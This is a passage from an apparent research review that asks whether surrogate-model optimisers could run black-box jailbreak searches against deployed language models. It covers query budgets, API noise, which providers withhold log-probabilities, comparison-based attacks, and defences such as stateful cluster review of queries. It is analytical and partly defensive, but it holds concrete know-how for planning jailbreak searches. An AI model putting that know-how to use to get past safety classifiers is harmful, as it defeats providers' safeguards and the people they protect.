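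Convergence would still guarantee only a local minimum. At p = q = 0, J rises when either probability increases alone, so a solver can stop at AA with a loss of 1 and never reach BB. No single token change improves the suffix AA.

### Direct search with a model as an adviser

Mesh adaptive direct search (MADS), the method behind the solver NOMAD, can use a quadratic model without relying on it for convergence. In each iteration, an optional search step can use the model to propose points, and a poll step tests points around the best one so far. A poor model wastes some queries, but the convergence guarantee comes from the poll step.

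*CatMADS* (Audet, Diouane and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to categorical variables, whose values have no natural order. The user or the algorithm defines a distance between categories, and the poll tests the m nearest alternatives to the current choice. Hamming distance is often too crude because it puts every replacement for a token at the same distance. In their experiments, Audet and colleagues instead derived distances from a model fitted to the objective. CatMADS gave the best results of the solvers they compared on 32 test problems that mixed categorical, integer and continuous variables.

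The paper defines four kinds of local minimum, and stronger guarantees require more evaluations. On a problem with continuous variables, much of the guarantee comes from the poll's shrinking steps. A suffix has only categorical variables, so the guarantee covers only the tested neighbours. If m is 100, a failed poll uses up to 100 queries and shows that none of the 100 chosen alternatives is better. If m covers every other suffix, a failed poll establishes a global minimum, but this requires an exhaustive search.

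*Derivative-free methods for mixed-integer nonsmooth constrained optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off for integer variables. Its algorithms converge to points that are stationary in a sense defined for such problems. They can escape poor local minima, but finding a global minimum requires searching large neighbourhoods. For a 20-token suffix, even checking that no single token change lowers the loss would take millions of queries, and a quadratic model can only help choose which of those changes to try first.

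## Can the solvers cope with the noise in a deployed model's answers?

NEWUOA treats every value it receives as exact. Its surrogate must match the values at all the interpolation points, so it reproduces any errors in them. With a deployed language model, these errors have several sources. The software samples the answer's tokens at random, and the probabilities it samples from vary between identical calls. The API may round the probabilities or leave some out, the judge can misread an answer, and the provider can change the model during a search.

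Averaging repeated queries reduces the errors from random sampling and varying computation, but not those from rounding, a change of model, or a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### How large the errors are

Noise from random sampling matters most when the searcher sees only whether an attempt succeeded. If a prompt works 10% of the time, each result is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the success rate. A searcher could reduce this noise by setting the temperature to zero, but not every provider allows it. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1.

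A deployed model's answers vary even at temperature zero. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The noise arises because a computer rounds its intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor handles several customers' requests together, and the order of its operations depends on what else it is processing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities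 varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1.

At the start of a jailbreak search, the compliant opening has a probability p close to zero, and the target-phrase loss uses log p. With two possible tokens, p depends only on the gap between their logits. If the gap changes by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ and log p by about (1 − p)δ. When p is close to zero, the change in p is therefore also close to zero, but the change in log p is close to δ. The table shows the effect of a change of 0.1.

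| Probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Fu and colleagues found that the logits vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The loss is therefore noisiest at the start of a search, when the phrase is unlikely. For a probability to vary by 5 points, the gap between the logits must move by at least 0.2, so one token's log-probability could plausibly be off by up to 0.1 either way. These errors add up over the tokens in a phrase, and answers from a commercial service that spreads requests over different processors may vary more.

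These errors at least average out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the same one-letter prompt to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. In their tests on open models, averages over ten calls were precise enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

Missing values are harder to handle. The APIs that Chauvin and colleagues examined returned log-probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the token a searcher needs isn't listed, the searcher knows only that it is no more likely than the last one listed. Chauvin and colleagues filled such gaps with the lowest listed value, which works for their purpose of detecting changes. A solver using that value would calculate a misleading slope, because the value tracks the probability of a different token.

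Rounding has a similar effect. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied services that choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. OpenAI's version gives two decimal places, and some others give four. They point out that rounded probabilities can leave a search without useful feedback. If an option's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.004, its negative logarithm falls by 3.7, but both probabilities round to 0.00 at two decimal places. Near a probability of 0.5, the same rounding changes the logarithm by at most about 0.01.

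Judges also add errors. Monteuuis and colleagues used two versions of Llama Guard to judge four attacks on open models. With the judge's temperature at zero, repeated verdicts always agreed. When they counted an attack as successful only if the judge flagged it ten times in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the measured success rate by between 15 and 54 percentage points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation. Requiring ten flags in a row magnifies small inconsistencies, since an answer that the judge flags 93% of the time passes all ten checks only 48% of the time.

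A searcher who runs the judge can remove this randomness by setting its temperature to zero. The judge's consistent mistakes remain, and a search can still exploit them.

Changes to the service are rarer. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. This is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a week-long search would have a 1.6% chance of meeting one. Their strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI.

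When a change occurs, a solver mixes values from two different functions. Suppose the change raises every loss by 0.5. If the solver evaluated one point before the change and another, 0.1 units away, after it, the fitted slope between them is wrong by 5. The change also affects a direct search, which keeps comparing new candidates with an earlier best value that may now be lower than any prompt can achieve.

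### Which APIs still return log-probabilities?

The noise may be a tenth of a unit of loss when the searcher can see log-probabilities, but a searcher who sees only text has to count successes instead. By late 2026, the main providers had withdrawn log-probabilities from many of their newest models or had never offered them.

OpenAI's API reference still lists log-probabilities as an optional output. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them or set the temperature only if the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support.

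Anthropic's documentation describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. It returns only one answer per request and never includes log-probabilities, even if the user requests them. It also ignores the seed, the number that would let a user repeat the same random choices. Zhang and colleagues give Anthropic's API as an example of the text-only setting.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests which had worked the day before now returned an error. A reply on Google's developer forum to J_Kvt's question, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, confirms that this is intended and applies to all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation,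 but this one matches the error message that users saw.

| Provider | Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not adjustable |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.7 and later | No | Fixed at 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | No | Not covered in the forum threads |

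Smaller providers share log-probabilities more freely. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. They obtained log-probabilities from 164 (23%), including all of xAI's models and many open-weight models. However, a searcher can usually run a copy of an open-weight model and calculate gradients directly, so scores from an API add little unless the provider has added its own filters or instructions.

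Log-probabilities would be less useful for reasoning models, even if the APIs returned them. A reasoning model writes a long sequence of tokens before its answer, and the probability of a compliant opening depends on those tokens. Each call would therefore give the log-probability after one randomly drawn line of reasoning, and the searcher would need to average the probabilities over many calls.

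### How noise limits the trust region

A solver can always improve a linear model by shrinking the trust region if the function f is smooth, the points are well placed and the values are exact. When the values are noisy, shrinking the region no longer always improves the model. Suppose that each value can be wrong by up to ε and that the slope of f changes by at most L per unit of distance.

In one variable, as in the earlier derivation, a slope taken from two exact values a distance Δ apart has an error proportional to LΔ. Noise can change the difference between the two values by up to 2ε, and dividing by Δ turns this into a slope error of up to 2ε/Δ. Without the constant factors, the total is

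slope error ≈ LΔ + ε/Δ

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to Δ is L − ε/Δ², which is zero at

Δ = √(ε/L)

At this radius the two parts are equal and the total is 2√(εL). The table uses L = 4 and ε = 0.01, which give a best radius of 0.05.

| Radius Δ | Error from curvature | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
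| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

As the radius shrinks below the best radius, the real difference between the two values shrinks too, but the noise stays the same. The solver then divides mostly noise by an ever smaller distance.

NEWUOA's rules can push it into this region, because noise distorts the ratio of actual to predicted decrease that controls the radius. Suppose the true slope is 1, the model is perfect and ε is 0.01. For a step of 0.05, the predicted decrease is 0.05 and the measured ratio can fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4. For a step of 0.01, it can range from −1 to 3. A low ratio leads the solver towards a smaller radius, where the ratio is even less reliable. The second radius, ρ, slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because NEWUOA eventually reduces ρ too.

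Noise affects estimates of curvature more than estimates of slope. The formula for curvature along an axis combines three values and divides by Δ², so noise can change the result by up to 4ε/Δ². At Δ = √(ε/L), this equals 4L, or four times the largest curvature the function can have. A radius that works well for estimating slopes is therefore too small for estimating curvature. This is another reason to use a linear model, as Ughi and colleagues did to save queries.

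If the searcher has log-probabilities, the noise would not by itself make the solver fail. Once the true gradient is shorter than about 2√(εL), the solver's estimate of its direction becomes unreliable. But in a quadratic bowl with curvature L in every direction, a gradient of that length means that the loss is already within 2ε of its minimum. With an error of ε = 0.1 per value, this is 0.2 units of loss. The gap would be larger in a long, narrow valley. It would also be larger in a search over thousands of coordinates, because the errors in many slopes combine.

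### When each query gives only yes or no

If the searcher learns only whether an attempt succeeded, the natural objective is the prompt's success rate. This rate can vary smoothly even though each result is 0 or 1, but estimating it takes many samples. With N samples of each of two prompts whose true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / N}

For rates of 2% and 3%, the numerator is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487. The true difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

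N = 4 × 0.0487 / 0.01² ≈ 1,950

The searcher therefore needs about 1,950 samples of each prompt, or 3,900 in all, to make one comparison. With that many samples, the true difference equals two standard errors, so the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time. For the measured difference to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the searcher needs about 3,900 samples of each prompt.

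| True success rates | Samples of each prompt |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 48 |
| 20% and 30% | 148 |
| 2% and 3% | about 1,950 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | about 19,950 |

Success rates are easy to compare once a prompt works fairly often, but by then the search is nearly over. Early in the search, a solver that used 1,950 queries at each of the 51 points needed to fit a linear model in 50 variables would make about 100,000 queries in total.

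With fewer samples, a weak prompt can look strong by chance. Suppose a searcher tries 100 prompts 50 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 2%. There is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times, for a measured rate of at least 8%. A solver that treats this value as exact will then reject a prompt with a true rate of 5%, unless chance inflates that prompt's measured rate too. Sampling the best prompt again corrects the error, but NEWUOA does not do this.

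When success rates are near zero, the solver has little to guide it. Suppose every prompt in the neighbourhood works once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts at each of 51 points, there is a 60% chance that all 5,100 fail, which leaves the fitted model exactly flat. If one attempt succeeds, the model slopes up towards that point, where the measured rate is 1%, a hundred times the true rate. A prompt ten times as likely to work as its neighbours would still fail all 100 attempts about 90% of the time.

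Unlike the cells of constant value that projection creates, this flat region contains different prompts with different success rates, but the samples are too few to show the difference. A finer judge helps only if failed answers differ in how close they come to complying, and StrongREJECT gives every refusal the same score. Log-probabilities would help far more. If the probability of a compliant opening rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the target-phrase loss falls by 2.3. A searcher could detect that drop with one query per prompt, even if each value were off by 0.1.

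### Methods designed for noisy functions

Specialists in derivative-free optimisation have known about these problems for a long time, and a supporter of model-based methods could fairly object that NEWUOA is the wrong solver to judge them by. The simplest change is to replace interpolation with regression. A regression model uses more points than it has coefficients and fits them as closely as possible without having to match each one. In one variable, with half of N points at each end of an interval from −Δ to Δ and a standard deviation of σ in each value, the standard error of the slope is

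σ / (Δ√N)

Using four times as many points at a fixed radius halves the error from noise. To halve the total error, the solver must also halve the radius to reduce the error from curvature. This doubles the error from noise, so the solver needs 16 times as many points.

Besides regression and averaging, Py-BOBYQA has a remedy for noise that needs fewer evaluations. When it detects that noise has stopped its progress, it restarts with a larger trust region and replaces some or all of its interpolation points. Its developers, Coralia Cartis, Lindon Roberts and colleagues, found in tests on noisy functions that restarts worked better than averaging or regression for the same number of evaluations. A restart can also help the solver leave a poor local minimum, and if it evaluates the old points again, it replaces values measured before an unannounced change to the service. Where the objective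 is flat, however, a restart only moves the search to another flat region.

Another remedy changes the test of a step. Shigeng Sun and Jorge Nocedal proposed in 2022 to add a multiple of the noise level to both parts of the ratio:

r = [f(x) − f(x + d) + cε] / [Q(x) − Q(x + d) + cε]

If c = 3 and ε = 0.01, and the model predicts a decrease of 0.01 but the measured value rises by 0.01, the ordinary ratio is −1, which would make NEWUOA shrink its region. The new ratio is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, so the solver keeps its radius. The extra terms hardly matter when the predicted decrease is large. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the method reaches only a neighbourhood of a solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the noise. The method also requires an estimate of ε, which a searcher can get by repeating one query several dozen times.

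Stochastic trust-region methods aim for full convergence by taking more samples as the region shrinks. Ruobing Chen, Matt Menickelly and Katya Scheinberg analysed one called STORM, which works even when some of its models are inaccurate. It converges with probability one to a point where the gradient is zero, provided the models and the estimated values are accurate with a high enough fixed probability at each iteration.

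The required accuracy determines the number of samples. STORM accepts a step only if the slope of its model is at least a fixed multiple of Δ. A step of length Δ then reduces the model by an amount of order Δ², and the errors in the estimated values must be smaller than this. The average of N samples has a standard error of σ/√N. Setting this equal to Δ², and leaving out constants, gives

N = σ² / Δ⁴

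For a yes-or-no result near a success rate of 50%, σ is 0.5.

| Radius Δ | Samples at each point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 |

Each halving of the radius Δ multiplies the number of samples by 16. Sara Shashaani, Fatemeh Hashemi and Raghu Pasupathy developed ASTRO-DF, which keeps sampling at a point until the estimated standard error is small compared with Δ². This saves samples where the noise is low, but the number still grows in proportion to Δ⁻⁴ when the noise is constant.

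In one respect, these methods suit a jailbreak search better than the table suggests, because the radius can't usefully shrink below a change of one token. The number of samples therefore needn't keep growing, but the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

People who optimise simulations also reduce noise by running two designs with the same random numbers, so that much of the noise cancels when they subtract one result from the other. A searcher could do this with a model on their own computer, but not through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface, which ignores the seed. Even where an API accepts a seed, a changed prompt may lead to a different answer from the first token on, and the shared random numbers may then no longer cancel much noise.

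These methods could probably handle the noise in log-probabilities, which is small and averages out. They offer much less to a searcher who sees only text and whose prompt almost never works, because 5,100 refusals don't contain a difference for any method to recover.

### Comparisons in place of numbers

Supporters of direct search suggest comparing two candidates instead of estimating their values. Even comparisons that are often wrong can be useful if they are repeated. If each comparison is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of nine comparisons is right 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the errors always favour the same candidate.

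Zhang and colleagues found that a target model can supply such comparisons in ordinary text. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts pictures, because they could compare its answers with its internal scores. When asked to rate its confidence as a number, the model almost always answered 0, 5 or 95, which hid the gradual progress of the search. It was much better at judging which of two pictures was closer to the goal. It wrongly chose the new picture only when the two were nearly equal. More often it missed a real improvement, which slows a search but doesn't misdirect it.

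Across the three kinds of attack tested, including jailbreaks, the searches needed between 5 and 450 queries on average. Larger and more capable models tended to give better comparisons, which made them easier to attack in this way. For example, attacks meant to make a model misidentify a picture succeeded on 5.3% of 57 pictures with the smallest Qwen model tested and 47.4% with the largest.

In that test, pictures optimised on substitute models did better than comparisons alone on nine of the ten targets. On Claude Opus 4, comparisons alone succeeded on 26.3% of the pictures and transfer on 31.6%, while a comparison search that started from the transferred pictures succeeded on 64.9%. The target's answers evidently added information that the substitutes lacked. The check against internal scores was done on pictures, which can change in small steps, so it is weaker evidence about comparisons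 between suffixes.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) shows that an automated search can defeat some of the strongest deployed safeguards with one bit of feedback per query. But the search triggers many flags that a provider could monitor.

Powell's solvers can't use a comparison as it stands. Interpolation needs a value at each point, and the ratio test needs the size of the decrease as well as its sign. A searcher could still fit a quadratic to comparisons by assuming that the chance of preferring x to y depends on the difference between their modelled losses:

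P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x) − Q(y)))

If Q is lower by 1 at x, the formula gives a 73% chance that the comparison favours x. The fit then chooses the coefficients that make the observed answers most likely. This keeps the surrogate and lets old comparisons inform later steps, but each answer supplies at most one bit, so even a linear surrogate in 50 variables would need many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues fitted no surrogate, and their search kept whichever candidate the model picked.

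## Does a fitted model repay its queries?

A searcher who fits a surrogate spends queries on building it and hopes to save more of them later. Suppose a direct search would need N queries to find a jailbreak. A surrogate that takes m queries to build and then makes the search s times faster needs m + N/s queries. It saves queries overall if

N > m × s / (s − 1)

If the surrogate halves the number of queries the search itself needs, a model that takes 51 queries to fit saves queries overall only when the direct search would need more than 102. For a model that takes 6,145 queries, that threshold is 12,290. Some direct searches need a few hundred queries and others more than 100,000, so whether the surrogate saves queries depends heavily on m, the number used to fit it.

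### Queries before the first informed step

The table shows how many function values a solver needs for its first model.

| Search space | Variables (n) | Linear model (n + 1) | NEWUOA's usual set (2n + 1) | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens with 2,560 numbers each | 51,200 | 51,201 | 102,401 | about 1.3 billion |
| 4 tokens with 768 numbers each | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,145 | 4,723,201 |
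| 6 tokens with 128 numbers each | 768 | 769 | 1,537 | 296,065 |
| 500 random coordinates | 500 | 501 | 1,001 | 125,751 |
| 10 features of a prompt | 10 | 11 | 21 | 66 |

The second row matches the image-prompt search by Maus and colleagues, which allowed 5,000 prompts for most tasks. NEWUOA would have exceeded that budget by 1,145 prompts before its first step. A linear model would have left 1,927 prompts for the search. With the smaller embeddings in the third row, NEWUOA's first model would take 31% of the same budget. Maus and colleagues could work within 5,000 prompts because they used a Gaussian process, which can make predictions from any number of values, while an interpolating quadratic needs a minimum number before it can be built.

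Unless the radius were large, projection would turn most of NEWUOA's 6,145 prompts into copies of the starting prompt. If the searcher has to average 100 answers to get one usable value, every count in the table must be multiplied by 100.

### A new random subspace for each step

One remedy is to build each model in only a few directions. *Randomized Subspace Derivative-Free Optimization with Quadratic Models and Second-Order Convergence* (Cartis and Roberts, 2024) describes a solver called RSDFO-Q that does this. It draws p random directions and considers only steps of the form Qs, where Q is an n × p matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors and s is a vector of p numbers. Like NEWUOA, the solver fits a least-change quadratic, here in s, and minimises it within a trust region. After each step, it replaces some of the directions with new random ones, and it replaces more if the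 step failed. It keeps some older values by projecting their points into the new subspace.

A random 50-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of the squared length of a gradient with 3,072 coordinates. If the function is a perfectly round bowl, the best step within the subspace removes the same 1.6% of the remaining height above the minimum. Each step takes 51 queries to fit a linear model and one to test the result. By this rough calculation, 37% of the height remains after 61 steps and about 3,200 queries. A linear model of all 3,072 variables would take about as many queries and would point straight at the minimum.

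The subspaces therefore don't reduce the total in this example, but they let the solver make its first move after 51 queries instead of 3,073. That suits an attack, which can stop as soon as one prompt works.

Cartis and Roberts (2026), in *A note on the complexity of random subspace model-based methods*, proved a general guarantee. With high probability, the solver reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most ε after a number of evaluations proportional to

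pn / ε²

The subspace dimension p doesn't have to grow with the number of variables n, but the bound on total queries is still proportional to n/ε², so doubling n doubles the bound. Standard full-space methods have a bound proportional to n²/ε². One full-space variant also achieves n/ε², but it is more sensitive to errors in the function values, which would be a serious drawback with a deployed model.

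Subspaces can also help a solver use curvature, but only if the function curves in few independent directions. Cartis and Roberts show that their second-order bound is better than the full-space bound only when (r log r)/ε is much smaller than n^(2/3), where r is the number of those directions. With 3,072 variables, n^(2/3) is about 211. If ε is 0.1 and r is only 10, (r log r)/ε is about 230, so ignoring constants, the condition isn't met.

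Chen and colleagues, in their 2023 work on subspace models, went further and determined every coefficient of the quadratic within the subspace. This takes (p+1)(p+2)/2 points, or 66 for ten directions and 1,326 for 50. They call a model Q-fully quadratic if, for every step s no longer than Δ,

|f(x + Qs) − m(s)| ≤ κ₁Δ³

‖Qᵀ∇f(x + Qs) − ∇m(s)‖ ≤ κ₂Δ²

‖Qᵀ∇²f(x + Qs)Q − ∇²m(s)‖ ≤ κ₃Δ

Here m(s) is the model's value at s, and Qᵀ∇f and Qᵀ∇²f Q are the slopes and curvatures of f within the subspace. The model can be inaccurate everywhere outside it.

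The constants in the error bounds depend on p, the number of directions, instead of n, the number of variables. If the solver's directions are perpendicular and all have length Δ, the error in the curvature is at most (4p + 1)LΔ, where L limits how fast the Hessian changes. The factor 4p + 1 is 41 for ten directions and 12,289 for a model of all 3,072 variables. Chen and colleagues proved that their solver converges with probability one, and the proof needs only the weaker, fully linear version of these bounds.

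These guarantees require the same smoothness and exact function values as the full-space guarantees, and the curvature bounds also require a Lipschitz Hessian. None of these guarantees therefore covers a loss computed after projection onto tokens.

The 2024 experiments tested the idea on ordinary smooth functions. On 90 problems with 25 to 120 variables, Py-BOBYQA in the full space did best, and RSDFO-Q did better with larger subspaces. On 28 problems with 1,000 to 5,000 variables, Py-BOBYQA's quadratic versions solved none because their own arithmetic used up the 12-hour time limit, so this doesn't show that they need more evaluations. Py-BOBYQA with a linear model made some progress, but every version of RSDFO-Q did better when compared by number of evaluations. The best subspaces had a tenth to a quarter as many dimensions as the problem, which for 3,072 variables would mean about 300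 to 770. Cartis and Roberts allowed about 100 evaluations per variable, or roughly 300,000 for a problem of that size.

### A small space chosen in advance

Another remedy is to choose a low-dimensional space once and never leave it. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, did this to adapt the language model RoBERTa to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They placed 50 adjustable vectors of 1,024 numbers before each text, which makes 51,200 variables, and wrote all of them as

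x = x₀ + Az

where x₀ is a starting prompt, A is a fixed random matrix and z has only 500 numbers. The search over z used 8,000 API calls. Its average score over seven tasks was 73.0, compared with 62.6 for handwritten prompts and 63.5 for adjusting the same kind of vectors by gradient descent.

The search method was CMA-ES, which draws samples from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It fits no surrogate, so the experiment is evidence for searching a small space but not for fitting a model. But fitting a linear model in 500 variables would take 501 calls, and NEWUOA's usual interpolation set would take 1,001, so one of Powell's solvers could have run within the same budget.

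Sun and colleagues found that a space of 100 coordinates often didn't include a good solution, while one of 1,000 could fit the training examples too closely. The best number was 200 on one task and 500 on another. Results also depended on the choice of A. *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (2023) notes that some studies draw A's entries from a uniform distribution and others from a normal one. Sun and colleagues got poor results when they first tried a standard normal distribution.

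Why should 500 random directions out of 51,200 contain a good prompt? Suppose the loss depends on x only through r combinations of its coordinates, so that loss(x) = g(Bᵀx), where B has r columns. Within the small space,

loss = g(Bᵀx₀ + BᵀAz)

If A is random and z has at least r coordinates, the matrix BᵀA has rank r with probability one. For any values of the r combinations, including those at the best prompt in the whole space, there is then a z that produces them. With r = 10, ten random coordinates are enough, no matter how many variables x has. But the required z may be very large, so a search confined to a box can miss it.

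Some evidence suggests that language models have this kind of structure. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting a few hundred random coordinates of RoBERTa's weights gave 90% of the performance of adjusting them all. But these were classification tasks, and a jailbreak, unlike classification, has to overcome training designed to prevent it. No similar measurement seems to exist for refusals. Black-box tuning also needs an API that accepts arbitrary vectors and returns logits, whereas a jailbreak search can normally send only tokens.

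The searcher could instead vary a few features of a prompt, such as length, formality and amount of background, and have a language model write text with those features. Unlike tokens, these features have a natural order, so a quadratic over them at least makes sense. With ten features, NEWUOA would need only 21 values to fit its first quadratic, whereas even five levels per feature give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations.

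Whether any of these combinations is a jailbreak depends on the share α that works. If α is one in 1,000, about 9,800 combinations work. If it is one in a billion, and each combination has an independent chance, there is only about a 1% chance that a jailbreak exists for any solver to find. A small space is therefore promising against a weakly defended model, or when the searcher already knows which features affect refusals. Literature searches found no test of a Powell solver on features of this kind. The writing model would add noise, because it can turn the same settings into different texts.

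### Why published query counts can't be ranked

Ranking attacks by the number of queries they used doesn't show whether a fitted model is worth the queries it takes to fit, because researchers allow the same attack very different numbers of queries. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites requests for another. In later comparisons, TriageFuzz's developers gave PAIR 25 queries per request, Beetham and colleagues gave it 90, and Sabolić, Basani and colleagues gave it 9,600 in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026).

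PAIR appears hundreds of times worse in Sabolić and colleagues' test because the feedback, the target and the definition of success had all changed. PAIR normally uses the target's answers and a judge's scores, but their version received only whether a safety classifier had blocked each query. They also picked 35 requests that were hard for another attack, and counted a success when the classifier let the request through, without checking what a model would have answered.

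The choice of test prompts can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that these models were especially vulnerable on that topic. Many "harmful" prompts in such collections aren't harmful, so a model may answer them without any attack, and an attack tested on them will seem to need very few queries.

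Starting prompts also matter, as Hayase and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 showed. The query count excludes both the work of writing a good starting prompt and evaluations on a substitute model, which can number in the hundreds of thousands.

Studies even differ in what they count as a query. Sun and colleagues counted API calls, each of which processed the whole training set. For a two-class task that set had 32 texts, so 8,000 calls meant processing 256,000 texts. Maus and colleagues counted 5,000 prompts, each of which produced five images.

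Average queries per success can also mislead when attacks solve different requests. Suppose attack A uses 20 queries on each of 100 requests and succeeds on 10, while attack B uses 500 on each and succeeds on 90. A uses 200 queries per success and B about 556. But A may have solved only the ten easiest requests, and B might have solved those just as quickly if it had stopped at each success. A fair test would give both attacks the same requests, starting prompts, feedback and judge, and plot successes against all queries used, including those spent on building a model. None of the comparisons of language-model attacks in the earlier sections tests a Powell solver this way.

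### Price, rate limits and strange text

Queries have often cost little in experiments. Hayase and colleagues' attack cost less than a dollar per string, and the picture attack on GPT-4o cost less than a dollar per request. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per query, NEWUOA's 6,145 starting values would cost about $6, and a search of 250,000 queries would cost $250. Long prompts and reasoning models would cost more, but price alone seems unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

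A rate limit slows the search. At 60 queries a minute, 6,145 queries take under two hours and 250,000 take almost three days. A provider can also ban an account that sends many suspicious requests. Both measures apply to individual accounts, and researchers who study monitoring generally assume that an attacker can use many.

Filters that block text a language model finds very unlikely would probably affect a quadratic solver more than most other attacks. Projecting the solver's vectors onto the nearest tokens usually gives a string of unrelated fragments, which such a filter should flag. The readable suffixes of GASP and the rewritten requests of PAIR should pass more easily. The filter might also block honest users who paste in code, tables or badly scanned documents. Literature searches found no controlled test of rate limits, bans or these filters against an attack that fits a surrogate.

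### Withholding and coarsening scores

Providers can also make each query less informative by withholding log-probabilities, the signal best suited to a fitted model, or by rounding them.

Sun and colleagues' work gives indirect evidence that coarse scores harm a search. Their optimiser did much worse when they replaced a loss based on logits with accuracy, which changes only when the model's chosen label changes. They explain that accuracy gives too little information about which direction to search.

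But an attack can succeed without scores. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses one bit of feedback per query, got past an ordinary safety classifier on 77% of the 35 requests, with up to 250,000 queries allowed for each. Withholding scores therefore seems likely to hurt surrogate methods more than attacks designed to use one bit of feedback.

When an API returns only text, honest customers also lose access to log-probabilities. Developers use these to measure a model's confidence, and Chauvin and colleagues used them to detect unannounced changes to a service.

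### Reviewing similar queries together

Most safety classifiers judge each query separately, so a search can send thousands of variations without any one of them revealing the pattern. A stateful defence judges each new query against a record of earlier ones. Sabolić and colleagues trace the idea to work on image classifiers. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed flagging a user whose new picture was too similar to that user's earlier ones, and in 2022 the Blacklight system extended the comparison to pictures from all users.

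Text is harder, because an attacker can reword a request while keeping its meaning. Honest chatbot users also often ask similar questions, so similarity alone isn't evidence of an attack. The defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested therefore has two stages. An embedding model converts each query into a vector and places it in a cluster with similar ones. When a cluster reaches five queries, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If so, the defence blocks every later query in that cluster, from any account.

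| Measure | Each query judged alone | With review of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Honest queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

PAIR's successes on 35 requests fall from 28 to 3, a drop far too large to be chance. However, the defence would block ten times as many honest queries, about 35,000 in a million instead of 3,500. Sabolić and colleagues took the honest queries from public collections of chats, so the rate on a provider's own traffic may differ. They also found that attackers can adapt their searches to defences of this kind and regain high success rates.

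A Powell solver's queries would probably be easy to group, although no study has tested this. All the points in an interpolation set lie near the best one, and in a suffix attack they all contain the same request. Most would differ by a few tokens or, after projection, by none. A linear model in 50 variables takes 51 such queries, ten times the number that triggered a review in this defence. When NEWUOA repairs the geometry of its set, it sends more queries from the same small region, and the queries become more alike as the radius shrinks.

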